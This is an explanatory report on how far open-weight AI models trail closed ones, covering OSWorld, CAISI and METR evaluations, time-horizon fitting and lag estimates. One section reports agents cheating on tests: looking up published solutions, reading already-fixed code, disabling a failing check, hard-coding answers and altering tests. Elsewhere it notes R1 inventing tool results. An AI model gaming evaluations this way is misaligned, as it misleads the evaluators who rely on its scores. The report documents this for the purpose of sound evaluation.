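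Kimi's comparison includes much lower scores for two other closed models, 8.6% for GPT-5.2 and 20.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both scores come from Moonshot's own tests and are poor evidence of what those models can do. Yutori lists several systems built around the older GPT-5 that scored above 60% in October 2025. Those systems could also run code, but another that couldn't still reached 53.6%. GPT-5.2 probably did badly because the test setup didn't suit it.

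By August 2026 the best closed model had moved ahead again. These are Yutori's results for models limited to 100 steps, without extra code tools:

| Model | Developer | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | August 2026 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August 2026 | 83.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | July 2026 | 80.7 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | H Company | April 2026 | 80.4 |
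| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | 75.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Alibaba | May 2026 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | April 2026 | 73.1 |

Kimi K2.6, the direct successor to K2.5, was 13 points behind Fable 5, but Moonshot had submitted it more than three months earlier. The list has no result for Kimi K3. Holo3 is a specialised model with 35 billion parameters, and H Company has generally released its smaller models for download. If Holo3 is among them, the gap was less than six points.

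All seven models scored above the 72% that computer science students achieved on the original tasks in 2024. Those students had not used the software before, and some of the tasks were faulty, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are better than an experienced office worker. If about a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, the top models are close to the highest score an agent can legitimately reach.

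XLANG Lab released a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, whereas the median task in the original took the students less than two minutes. Claude Opus 5 leads Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with 44.3% of tasks fully completed, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 39.3%. Opus 5 scored lower at its second-highest effort setting (33.3%) than at the one below it (36.9%), so differences of a few points on this test may be noise.

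The best agents no longer rely on the screen alone. The system with the highest score on Yutori's full list, 90.2%, can also run code. *OpenGCUA* (2026) treats this change as a turning point and proposes an open model that chooses whether to click through a program or write a script. Such an agent's coding ability directly affects how well it can use a computer.

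## What outside testers found

Developers who publish their own scores choose the tests, the harness and the number of attempts. In 2025 two American organisations ran the same tests on open-weight and closed models. One was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other was METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Both found open-weight agents further behind than the launch announcements suggested, although closed models also scored lower in CAISI's tests than in their developers' own.

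### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results for three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss). The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines rather than through DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The tests covered ability, cost, censorship and security, and in the security tests CAISI found DeepSeek's agents much easier to hijack.

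CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November and published its scores in December next to the earlier ones. These are percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 78.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 79.3 |
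| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | open | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss | open | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 | 72.6 |

In CVE-Bench, an agent has to break into a server through a known flaw. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions, each with a secret text string to find. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions and involves no agent work.

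K2 Thinking was three points behind GPT-5 on GPQA and five points ahead of Opus 4. It had the highest score of all seven models on SMT 2025, a mathematics test. It fell much further behind GPT-5 on agent tasks, trailing by 15 points on CVE-Bench and 33 on Cybench. But the Cybench gap partly reflects GPT-5's unusual strength on that test, since Opus 4 led K2 Thinking by only seven points there and scored below gpt-oss.

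CAISI called K2 Thinking a modest improvement on DeepSeek-V3.1. That fits its 1.4-point gain in bug fixing and its tie on Cybench. Its 14-point lead on CVE-Bench fits less well, but CAISI's version of that test is small. One of its analyses used 15 tasks, and at that size a 14-point lead would be about two tasks.

### One test, two sets of scores

Moonshot reported that K2 Thinking scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 bug fixes, but CAISI measured 56.2%. The closed models also scored lower in CAISI's tests than in their launch figures, so the difference alone doesn't show that Moonshot badly inflated its score. An asterisk marks commonly quoted launch figures that were not checked against the developer's document.

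| Model | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9* | 63.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 5.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3* | 56.2 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66.0* | 54.8 | 11.2 |

GPT-5, a closed model, lost 12 points, so most of K2 Thinking's loss is probably not due to its being open-weight. The gap between the two grew from 3.6 points to 6.8. On a test of about 500 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about two points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about three, so the growth in the gap could be noise. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost slightly less than GPT-5, and its gap with GPT-5 shrank from 8.9 points to 8.2.

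The choice of closed model makes more difference. K2 Thinking was 1.2 points behind Opus 4 by the developers' figures and 10.5 points behind by CAISI's, a discrepancy that is harder to put down to chance. By the developers' figures, GPT-5 was better than Opus 4 at fixing bugs, but by CAISI's it was worse.

In a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI (2026) acknowledges that the SWE-bench scores it measures tend to be lower than those others report. It attributes this to its instructions to the model, harness and token budget. Every model in that evaluation used the same simple harness and had a budget of 500,000 tokens per bug, with some kinds of token counting for more than others. Developers testing their own models can use a harness that suits the model and let the model run for longer.

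An equal budget puts a model that uses many tokens to reach an answer at a disadvantage. K2 Thinking uses many tokens, according to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs its own tests of models, spent $1,172 running the faster hosted version on its main set of benchmarks, more than for any other model except Grok 4. If K2 Thinking ran out of tokens on some bugs, its CAISI score would understate what it can do with a larger budget. CAISI did not publish how often that happened.

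Artificial Analysis also produced the most favourable independent results for K2 Thinking. The model scored 67 on the company's main set of benchmarks, the Intelligence Index, against 68 for GPT-5. But the index does not measure agent ability alone, since it also covers knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. K2 Thinking completed 93% of the phone-support tasks in τ²-bench. The outside results disagree less than they first appear to, because CAISI also found the model close to GPT-5 on science questions, and developers' own scores had come closest to parity with closed models on tool calling.

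### How METR turns results into minutes

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR draws its tasks from three collections. HCAST covers software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. RE-Bench contains a few hard research problems in machine learning, and SWAA contains very short software tasks that even old models can sometimes do.

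The calculation has three steps.

1. *Time people.* METR hires professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they know little about the project beforehand, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer.
2. *Run the agent.* The model attempts each task several times. In the mid-2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, this meant eight attempts at each of 131 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.
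3. *Fit a curve.* METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the time $t$ that a person needs:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t=h$ the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For R1-0528, $h$ was 31 minutes, and the curve reached 80% for tasks of just under 4 minutes, which makes $\beta$ about 0.65. On the same curve, the model has a 29% chance of completing a two-hour task. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 92 minutes, would have a 44% chance.

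A horizon of 31 minutes measures how much human work an agent can replace, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, as METR (2026) points out. A model's success rate also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

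### The closed models they matched

In June 2025 METR concluded that DeepSeek's latest models were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024. The table gives time horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals for the open-weight models. The last column gives the longest horizon METR had measured for any closed model released by then.

| Open-weight model | Horizon | Closed model with a similar horizon | Longest closed horizon |
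|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 5 (2–11) | GPT-4, March 2023: 5 | o1-preview: 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: 18 | o1: 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version: 29 | o1: 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | o1-preview, September 2024: 22 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version: 29 | o3: 92 |
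| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 58* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 54 | GPT-5: 137 |

The K2 Thinking figure is less certain than the others because METR, which added the model to its page on 19 November 2025, shows the estimate only on a chart. The value usually quoted is 58 minutes. If that is right, K2 Thinking could handle tasks nearly twice as long as R1-0528 could six months earlier. Closed models had improved at a similar rate. From DeepSeek-V3 onwards, the best closed model's horizon was always about one and a half to three times that of the new open-weight model.

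METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* reports that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes repeated the same unsuccessful action many times and behaved more like a chatbot than an agent. A basic harness that had worked well for most leading models did not work for V3, so METR switched to one that asks the model for a plan and six possible commands, has the model rate each command twice, and runs the highest-rated one.

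R1 sometimes called a tool and then made up the result before the harness had run anything. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* gave R1 a horizon of 35 minutes and V3 a horizon of 33. METR later revised its task set, which lowered both figures to those in the table, so horizons from different versions are not comparable. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 beat V3 by 30 points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, but these large gains on self-contained programming problems hardly carried over to agent work. Of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, SWE-bench Verified was the closest to METR's tasks, and R1's lead of only seven points there was a better indication of METR's result.

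The reliability of such comparisons is disputed. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of METR's original tasks take a person between one and four hours, far too few to support conclusions about open and closed models. It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but received a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed everything between two and four hours. The fitted curve is also sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

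The objection applies more to the horizon lengths in minutes than to the ranking of the models. Much of the uncertainty in METR's estimates comes from which tasks are in the set. An unusually hard set lowers every model's horizon, so a comparison between two models is more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. R1-0528 and V3-0324 are still too close to rank with confidence, but the threefold difference between R1-0528 and o3 is much less likely to be due to the selection of tasks.

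### Why a model might do worse in outside tests

A model may have memorised a public test during training. METR checked DeepSeek-V3 for this by giving it original GPQA questions, reworded versions, and 18 questions that the test's creators had never published. V3 did about as well on the reworded questions and about 10% better on the unpublished ones, so its GPQA score was probably genuine. The check didn't cover bug-fixing tests, but memorisation cannot easily explain why K2 Thinking's score on one of these fell from 71.3% when Moonshot ran it to 56.2% when CAISI did. Both used the same public test, so remembered fixes would have helped in both cases.

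Memorisation could instead explain a model doing well on public tests and badly on private ones. The best evidence for that pattern comes from 2026, when CAISI used a private test, PortBench, in which an agent rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on PortBench. GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and 78.0%, so it led by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one.

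Claude Opus 4.8 also dropped, from 87.1% to 60.7%, which suggests that PortBench is harder for some models regardless of what they have memorised. It also requires a different kind of work. GLM-5.2 may have trained so heavily on GitHub bug fixes that it is better at them than at programming in general, even if it has memorised no answers. Either way, a company should not expect the SWE-bench score to predict results on its own unpublished code.

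Faulty hosting can lower a model's score even when nothing is wrong with the model. METR ran the open-weight models it tested through outside hosting companies, and it discarded about 3% of R1's runs because unstable servers had made them time out. An unreliable service also kept METR from giving a larger token budget to Qwen2.5-72B, the only model in the June tests that it thought might have benefited from one. K2's broken tool calls on vLLM show that worse faults are possible.

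CAISI avoids the hosting companies' mistakes by running the weights itself, but it can still make its own. In 2026 it guarded against this by checking that it could reproduce the developers' GPQA scores. This check would reveal a badly configured model, but GPQA involves no tools, so it would probably miss a fault in how the software handles tool calls. It might also miss software that drops a model's reasoning between calls. In MiniMax's own tests, dropping the reasoning lowered M2's score on SWE-bench Verified by only about two points, so that fault would be unlikely to explain most of K2 Thinking's 15-point fall.

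A harness can also suit one model better than another. METR spent about one working day adapting its setup to each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and thought a different harness might get much better results from them. METR had more help with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed coding model from November 2025. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's results.

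That model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness and under an hour in OpenAI's own Codex. The comparison was preliminary and the tasks were not exactly the same, but switching to Codex seems to have been enough to lower a leading closed model to about K2 Thinking's level. An outside tester's harness is therefore not always a disadvantage.

### Closed models that looked up the answers

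The agents in CAISI's tests often had internet access, and some used it to cheat. In November 2025 CAISI published an analysis of its old test records. A language model searched the records for suspicious runs, and people checked the successful ones. CAISI distinguishes training on a test's answers from finding them during the test. The second can happen even if the test is newer than the model.

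On Cybench, GPT-5 found published solutions online in three cases and submitted the secret strings from them. OpenAI's o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked at a newer version of the software that already contained the bug fix. Other models exploited the grading. In one task, the agent was supposed to crash a server through a particular flaw, but GPT-4o instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. Opus 4 also passed CVE-Bench tasks without using the intended flaw, and o4-mini passed one bug-fixing task by disabling the check that was failing.

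CAISI found no case in which DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528 successfully looked up an answer. These models tried to cheat in other ways, such as guessing the secret strings, which never worked for any model. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, and it lists no results for V3.1 or K2 Thinking.

Successful cheating would have raised the closed models' scores and made the gap look wider, but not by much. If GPT-5's three cases of cheating had been three whole Cybench tasks out of 40, they would have added 7.5 points to its score, and it led K2 Thinking and V3.1 by 33. Two bug fixes out of about 500 would add less than half a point.

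METR scores a run as a failure if the model succeeds by cheating. It found 15 cheating attempts in R1-0528's 1,048 runs, mostly hard-coded answers or altered tests, and none earned full marks. The rule can matter more for a stronger model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon would have risen from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes if METR had counted its cheating as success.

### CAISI's stake in the result

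CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win. When the DeepSeek results came out, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) noted that the findings could help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

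A tester can get the result it prefers without falsifying anything, by choosing which models to compare, which tests to run and how many tokens to allow. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that CAISI's comparison left out the new version of DeepSeek's model released that week, though CAISI could hardly have tested it in time.

CAISI's published methods partly address the concern that it favors American models. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI says it chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, gave all models the same harness and budgets, and used the settings DeepSeek recommended. Its statement about choosing benchmarks in advance is weaker evidence for the 2025 evaluations, which came earlier. But CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American models, including cheating by OpenAI's and Anthropic's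 models and K2 Thinking's first place in mathematics.

Outsiders can rerun SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, which are public, on the same weights that CAISI downloaded, but they cannot rerun CAISI's private tests. METR has its own ties to American developers, and OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication. But METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen before CAISI ran its tests, using different and mostly private tasks, and also found that the open-weight models trailed the best closed ones.

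## How the gap is measured, and whether it narrowed

Published estimates range from open-weight models being level with the best closed models to being about a year behind them, and some of the widest disagreements are about a single model. The estimates differ in which tests they are based on, what counts as catching up, and whether the gap is given in points or months.

### Points and months

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Using an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale, Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, the time between those two releases.

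The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in points between the best open-weight model and the best closed model on a given day. On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance and the score gap is the vertical distance. The difference between R1 and o1-preview was not the score gap on 20 January 2025, because OpenAI had already released the stronger o1.

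R1's 130 days is a backward-looking lag, which is how far back one has to go to find a closed model no better than today's best open-weight model. A forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will need to reach today's best closed model, and in January 2025 nobody could know that for o1. It can now be estimated with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In the version Epoch AI published in May 2026, R1's update of 28 May 2025 scored 142.2, just under o1's 142.8, and Alibaba's July 2025 update of Qwen3-235B scored 145.8. Open-weight models therefore took about six to eight months to reach o1, longer than R1's backward-looking lag of 130 days.

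Most published lags are backward-looking, since a forward-looking lag requires a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) gives both for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company announced in July 2026. K3's backward-looking lag on the ECI was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking lag is measured against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April. If the trend of the best Chinese models continues, they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, or in under nine months at the faster pace of Moonshot's own models. Both forecasts rely on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

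### How a score gap shrinks while the lag stays the same

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the ECI. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's ability $C$, the benchmark's difficulty $D$, and a slope $\alpha$ that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Far above or below that point, even large differences in ability hardly change the score.

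A hypothetical benchmark has a slope of 0.21, the value Epoch AI estimates for ARC-AGI's visual puzzles. An open-weight model starts with an ability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, and the best closed model starts eight ECI points higher. Both gain two points a month.

| Month | Open-weight model | Closed model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| 4 | 84% | 97% | 12 points |
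| 8 | 97% | 99% | 3 points |

The open-weight model always reaches the closed model's score exactly four months later, and the difference in ability never changes. The score gap still shrinks by more than 90% because the closed model's score approaches the maximum.

In early 2025, Epoch AI found that o1 led the best downloadable model it had tested, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 points on the science test GPQA Diamond. In CAISI's tests of spring 2026, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by six points, 96% to 90%. The two comparisons come from different testers, and Phi-4 was a small model that R1 soon overshadowed. Even without those problems, the drop from 20 points to six would be weak evidence about the lag, because GPT-5.5 had only four points left to gain.

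### Epoch AI's three estimates

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. Its main example, as reported by TIME, was Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

By October 2025, Epoch AI had used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how far open-weight models lagged closed ones, with a headline figure of three months. For each ECI level that an open-weight model had reached, it measured how much earlier a closed model had first reached that level. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was seven ECI points, about the difference between o3 and GPT-5.

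Most of the fall from a year to three months can't be due to open-weight models catching up rapidly. The three-month figure is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, so it includes the period the earlier estimate described. The newer method also counts an open-weight model as caught up when its score is not statistically distinguishable from the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counts as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

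The average also leaves out the lag for scores that no open-weight model had yet reached, however long ago a closed model reached them. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with a score of 144. At the end of October, the best open-weight model with an ECI score was R1's May update, at just under 140. However, Epoch AI had too few results to score newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, which made the gap then look larger than it probably was.

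For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI changed the procedure and went day by day:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available that day.
2. Recalculate all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results.
3. Count the open-weight model as level with an earlier closed leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.
4. Take the most recent date on which the leading closed model passes that check, and count the days since.

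The average lag was four months and the average score gap was eight points. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, two points below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5, but the uncertainty on each score covers around ten points, so a lenient rule can count the two models as tied where a strict rule would not.

Epoch AI describes its later estimate of the gap, four months, as slightly more than its earlier estimate of three. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval, and the earlier estimate is an average over score levels while the later one is an average over days.

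### Public and private tests

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. A more direct method is to measure the lag on each benchmark separately. For each score threshold (5%, 10%, 15% and so on), the lag is the time between a closed model first passing it and an open-weight model doing the same. Each lag is dated to the open-weight model's release.

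Applying this method to 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 produced about 110 lags. Open-weight models trailed closed models by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. In both groups the lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and grew afterwards.

The two groups share no benchmarks, so the similar trend is unlikely to be an accident of one test. The difference between the groups is harder to interpret. Training on public questions, or on similar tasks, would inflate open-weight models' scores on public tests. But faulty hosting would lower their scores on private tests, which testers often run through outside companies to keep the questions from the developer. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and closed models have been given ARC-AGI tasks through their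 developers' services. Either could raise the closed models' scores.

Many of the public scores come from the developers, which is a further weakness. No benchmark covers every model, so someone has to judge whether a missing model would have reached a given score earlier. Here Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and people overruled it in some cases. A difference of about four months between public and private tests is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figures could easily change by a month or two.

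### CAISI on DeepSeek V4

CAISI found the same difference with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own benchmarks, it was similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

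$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

This is the ECI formula with every slope set to one, applied to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$. If two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI publishes the abilities on a scale where 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 800, so the difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200:

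$$3^{2.3}\approx 12$$

GPT-5.5's odds of completing any given task are about 12 times V4's. (The tripling is rounded. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 gives the scale as a factor of ten for every 400 points, which makes the ratio about 14.) If V4 completes a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it about 93% of the time. If V4 completes a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it 99.7% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

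That is roughly the pattern in CAISI's results, given here as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | 97 | 100 | 3 |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | 96 | 99 | 3 |
| FrontierScience, science problems | 74 | 79 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixing | 74 | 81 | 7 |
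| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46 | 79 | 33 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | 44 | 78 | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32 | 71 | 39 |

The eight-month figure is open to criticism. The models score within seven points of each other on six of the nine benchmarks, so most of the gap comes from the other three. V4's result on one of those, the hacking challenges, is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also weights five subject areas equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test, so one set of puzzles counts as much as three mathematics tests combined.

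However, the three benchmarks with large differences also have the most room to show a difference. Two of them, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use tasks that are not public, so V4 could not have trained on them. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. The two-month figure is therefore the weaker measure of general ability, though eight months may overstate the gap for someone who only needs bug fixes.

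CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open-weight ones. This makes little difference to V4's lag, because the leading American models were closed and V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. Two months later, in July 2026, CAISI used the same approach and judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That is a lag of about six months, two months shorter than V4's. But the set of benchmarks had changed and no longer included ARC-AGI-2, so the shorter lag is not necessarily progress.

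### Shorter lags from Artificial Analysis

Raschka's method is simpler. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

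K3.1 Pro's score stayed the same over those 29 days, but its lag grew and will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag therefore follows a sawtooth pattern, and a figure taken on release day is a low point. Epoch AI's 2026 average also includes the long waits between releases, so it should be higher than the release-day lags even if both used the same scores.

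yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied nearly the same rule to another Artificial Analysis index and found a clear narrowing. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, when the matching closed model was Claude 3 Opus, and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. That is the opposite of the trend on the 17 separate benchmarks, where the lag was near its smallest in early 2025.

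The peak of almost ten months is probably exaggerated. The index consists of tests that are hard for 2026 models, and yaroslavvb warns that the oldest models score so low on it that their order is noisy. V3 and Claude 3 Opus are not the oldest, but tests designed for 2026 models are still a poor way to rank them. The ECI, which includes easier benchmarks, put V3 at 132.3 in October 2025, above the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0. The first closed models to score higher than V3 were OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024, so by this measure V3 was about three and a half months behind. Without the high starting peak, the narrowing on yaroslavvb's chart would be much smaller.

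### Does each catch-up take half as long?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using different benchmarks for different periods. Their study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own four or so benchmarks. They ran most of the tests themselves and scored models relative to the best one of the era. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era.

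In the early era, which ran to 2024, the tests covered school mathematics, short programming problems and general knowledge. Llama 2 started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open-weight model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the reasoning era, R1 started 12.1 points behind, and its May 2025 update caught up 8.5 months after o1-preview was released. The agentic era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models need to catch up halves with each era.

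The trend covers only three eras, and its last step depends on which model marks the start of the agentic era. GPT-5.2 came out about two weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 passed it six months later. If the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2, the time open-weight models took to catch up fell by less than a third from the reasoning era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because, in their view, its reliability made agents practical. That is a reasonable reading of the history, but their tests did not measure it.

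The cycle they describe is more convincing than the halving of the gap. A closed developer pulls ahead with an advance, such as training models to reason. Others work out how it was done and catch up, until the next advance. On this account, whether the gap is narrowing depends heavily on when in the cycle one measures it.

### One model, several lags

Comparing estimates for the same open-weight model removes any real change over time and leaves only the differences in method:

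| Open-weight model | Shortest lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | none (Epoch Capabilities Index) | 71 days (Artificial Analysis Progress Index) |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.5 months (Epoch Capabilities Index) | 9.8 months (Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 months (DeepSeek's chosen tests) | 8 months (US government tests) |
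| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months (Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index) | 6 months (US government tests) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | none (SemiAnalysis's agentic tests) | 4.4–5.3 months (Epoch Capabilities Index) |

Llama 3.1 has two different lag estimates mostly because the two methods treat ties differently. It scored 128 on the ECI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, which Epoch AI treats as a tie. Raschka's rule makes no allowance for noise, so it starts counting a lag from any closed model with even a slightly higher score.

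For the other models, the choice of tests matters more. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. K3 was about a month and a half behind on that index. The ECI also covers mathematics and factual knowledge, and it weights benchmarks by how well they separate models. K3 was weak at hard mathematics. K3's ECI score was preliminary, based on a handful of benchmarks, but the difference of three months or more is probably real.

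Open-weight models are not clearly closer to the frontier as agents than in general, because V4 did badly on PortBench and the hacking challenges, which are also agent tests. The agent tests with more favourable results are public and popular, so developers can practise on similar tasks. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests, on which K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5. SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it.

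Even for the same closed model, the measured gap can vary by test. R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days on Raschka's index, while an open-weight model took 8.5 months to do so on Cloutier and colleagues' tests. On WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, open-weight models had not reached the level of OpenAI's o1 models after 11 months.

All these methods also measure the lag from a closed model's release, when its developer may already have had the model for months. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by late February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch. If open-weight developers release their models sooner after training, the difference in what each side can build is larger than the measured lag. For a member of the public choosing between models, release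 dates are the right ones to use.

### Where "closing the gap" holds for 2024 and 2025

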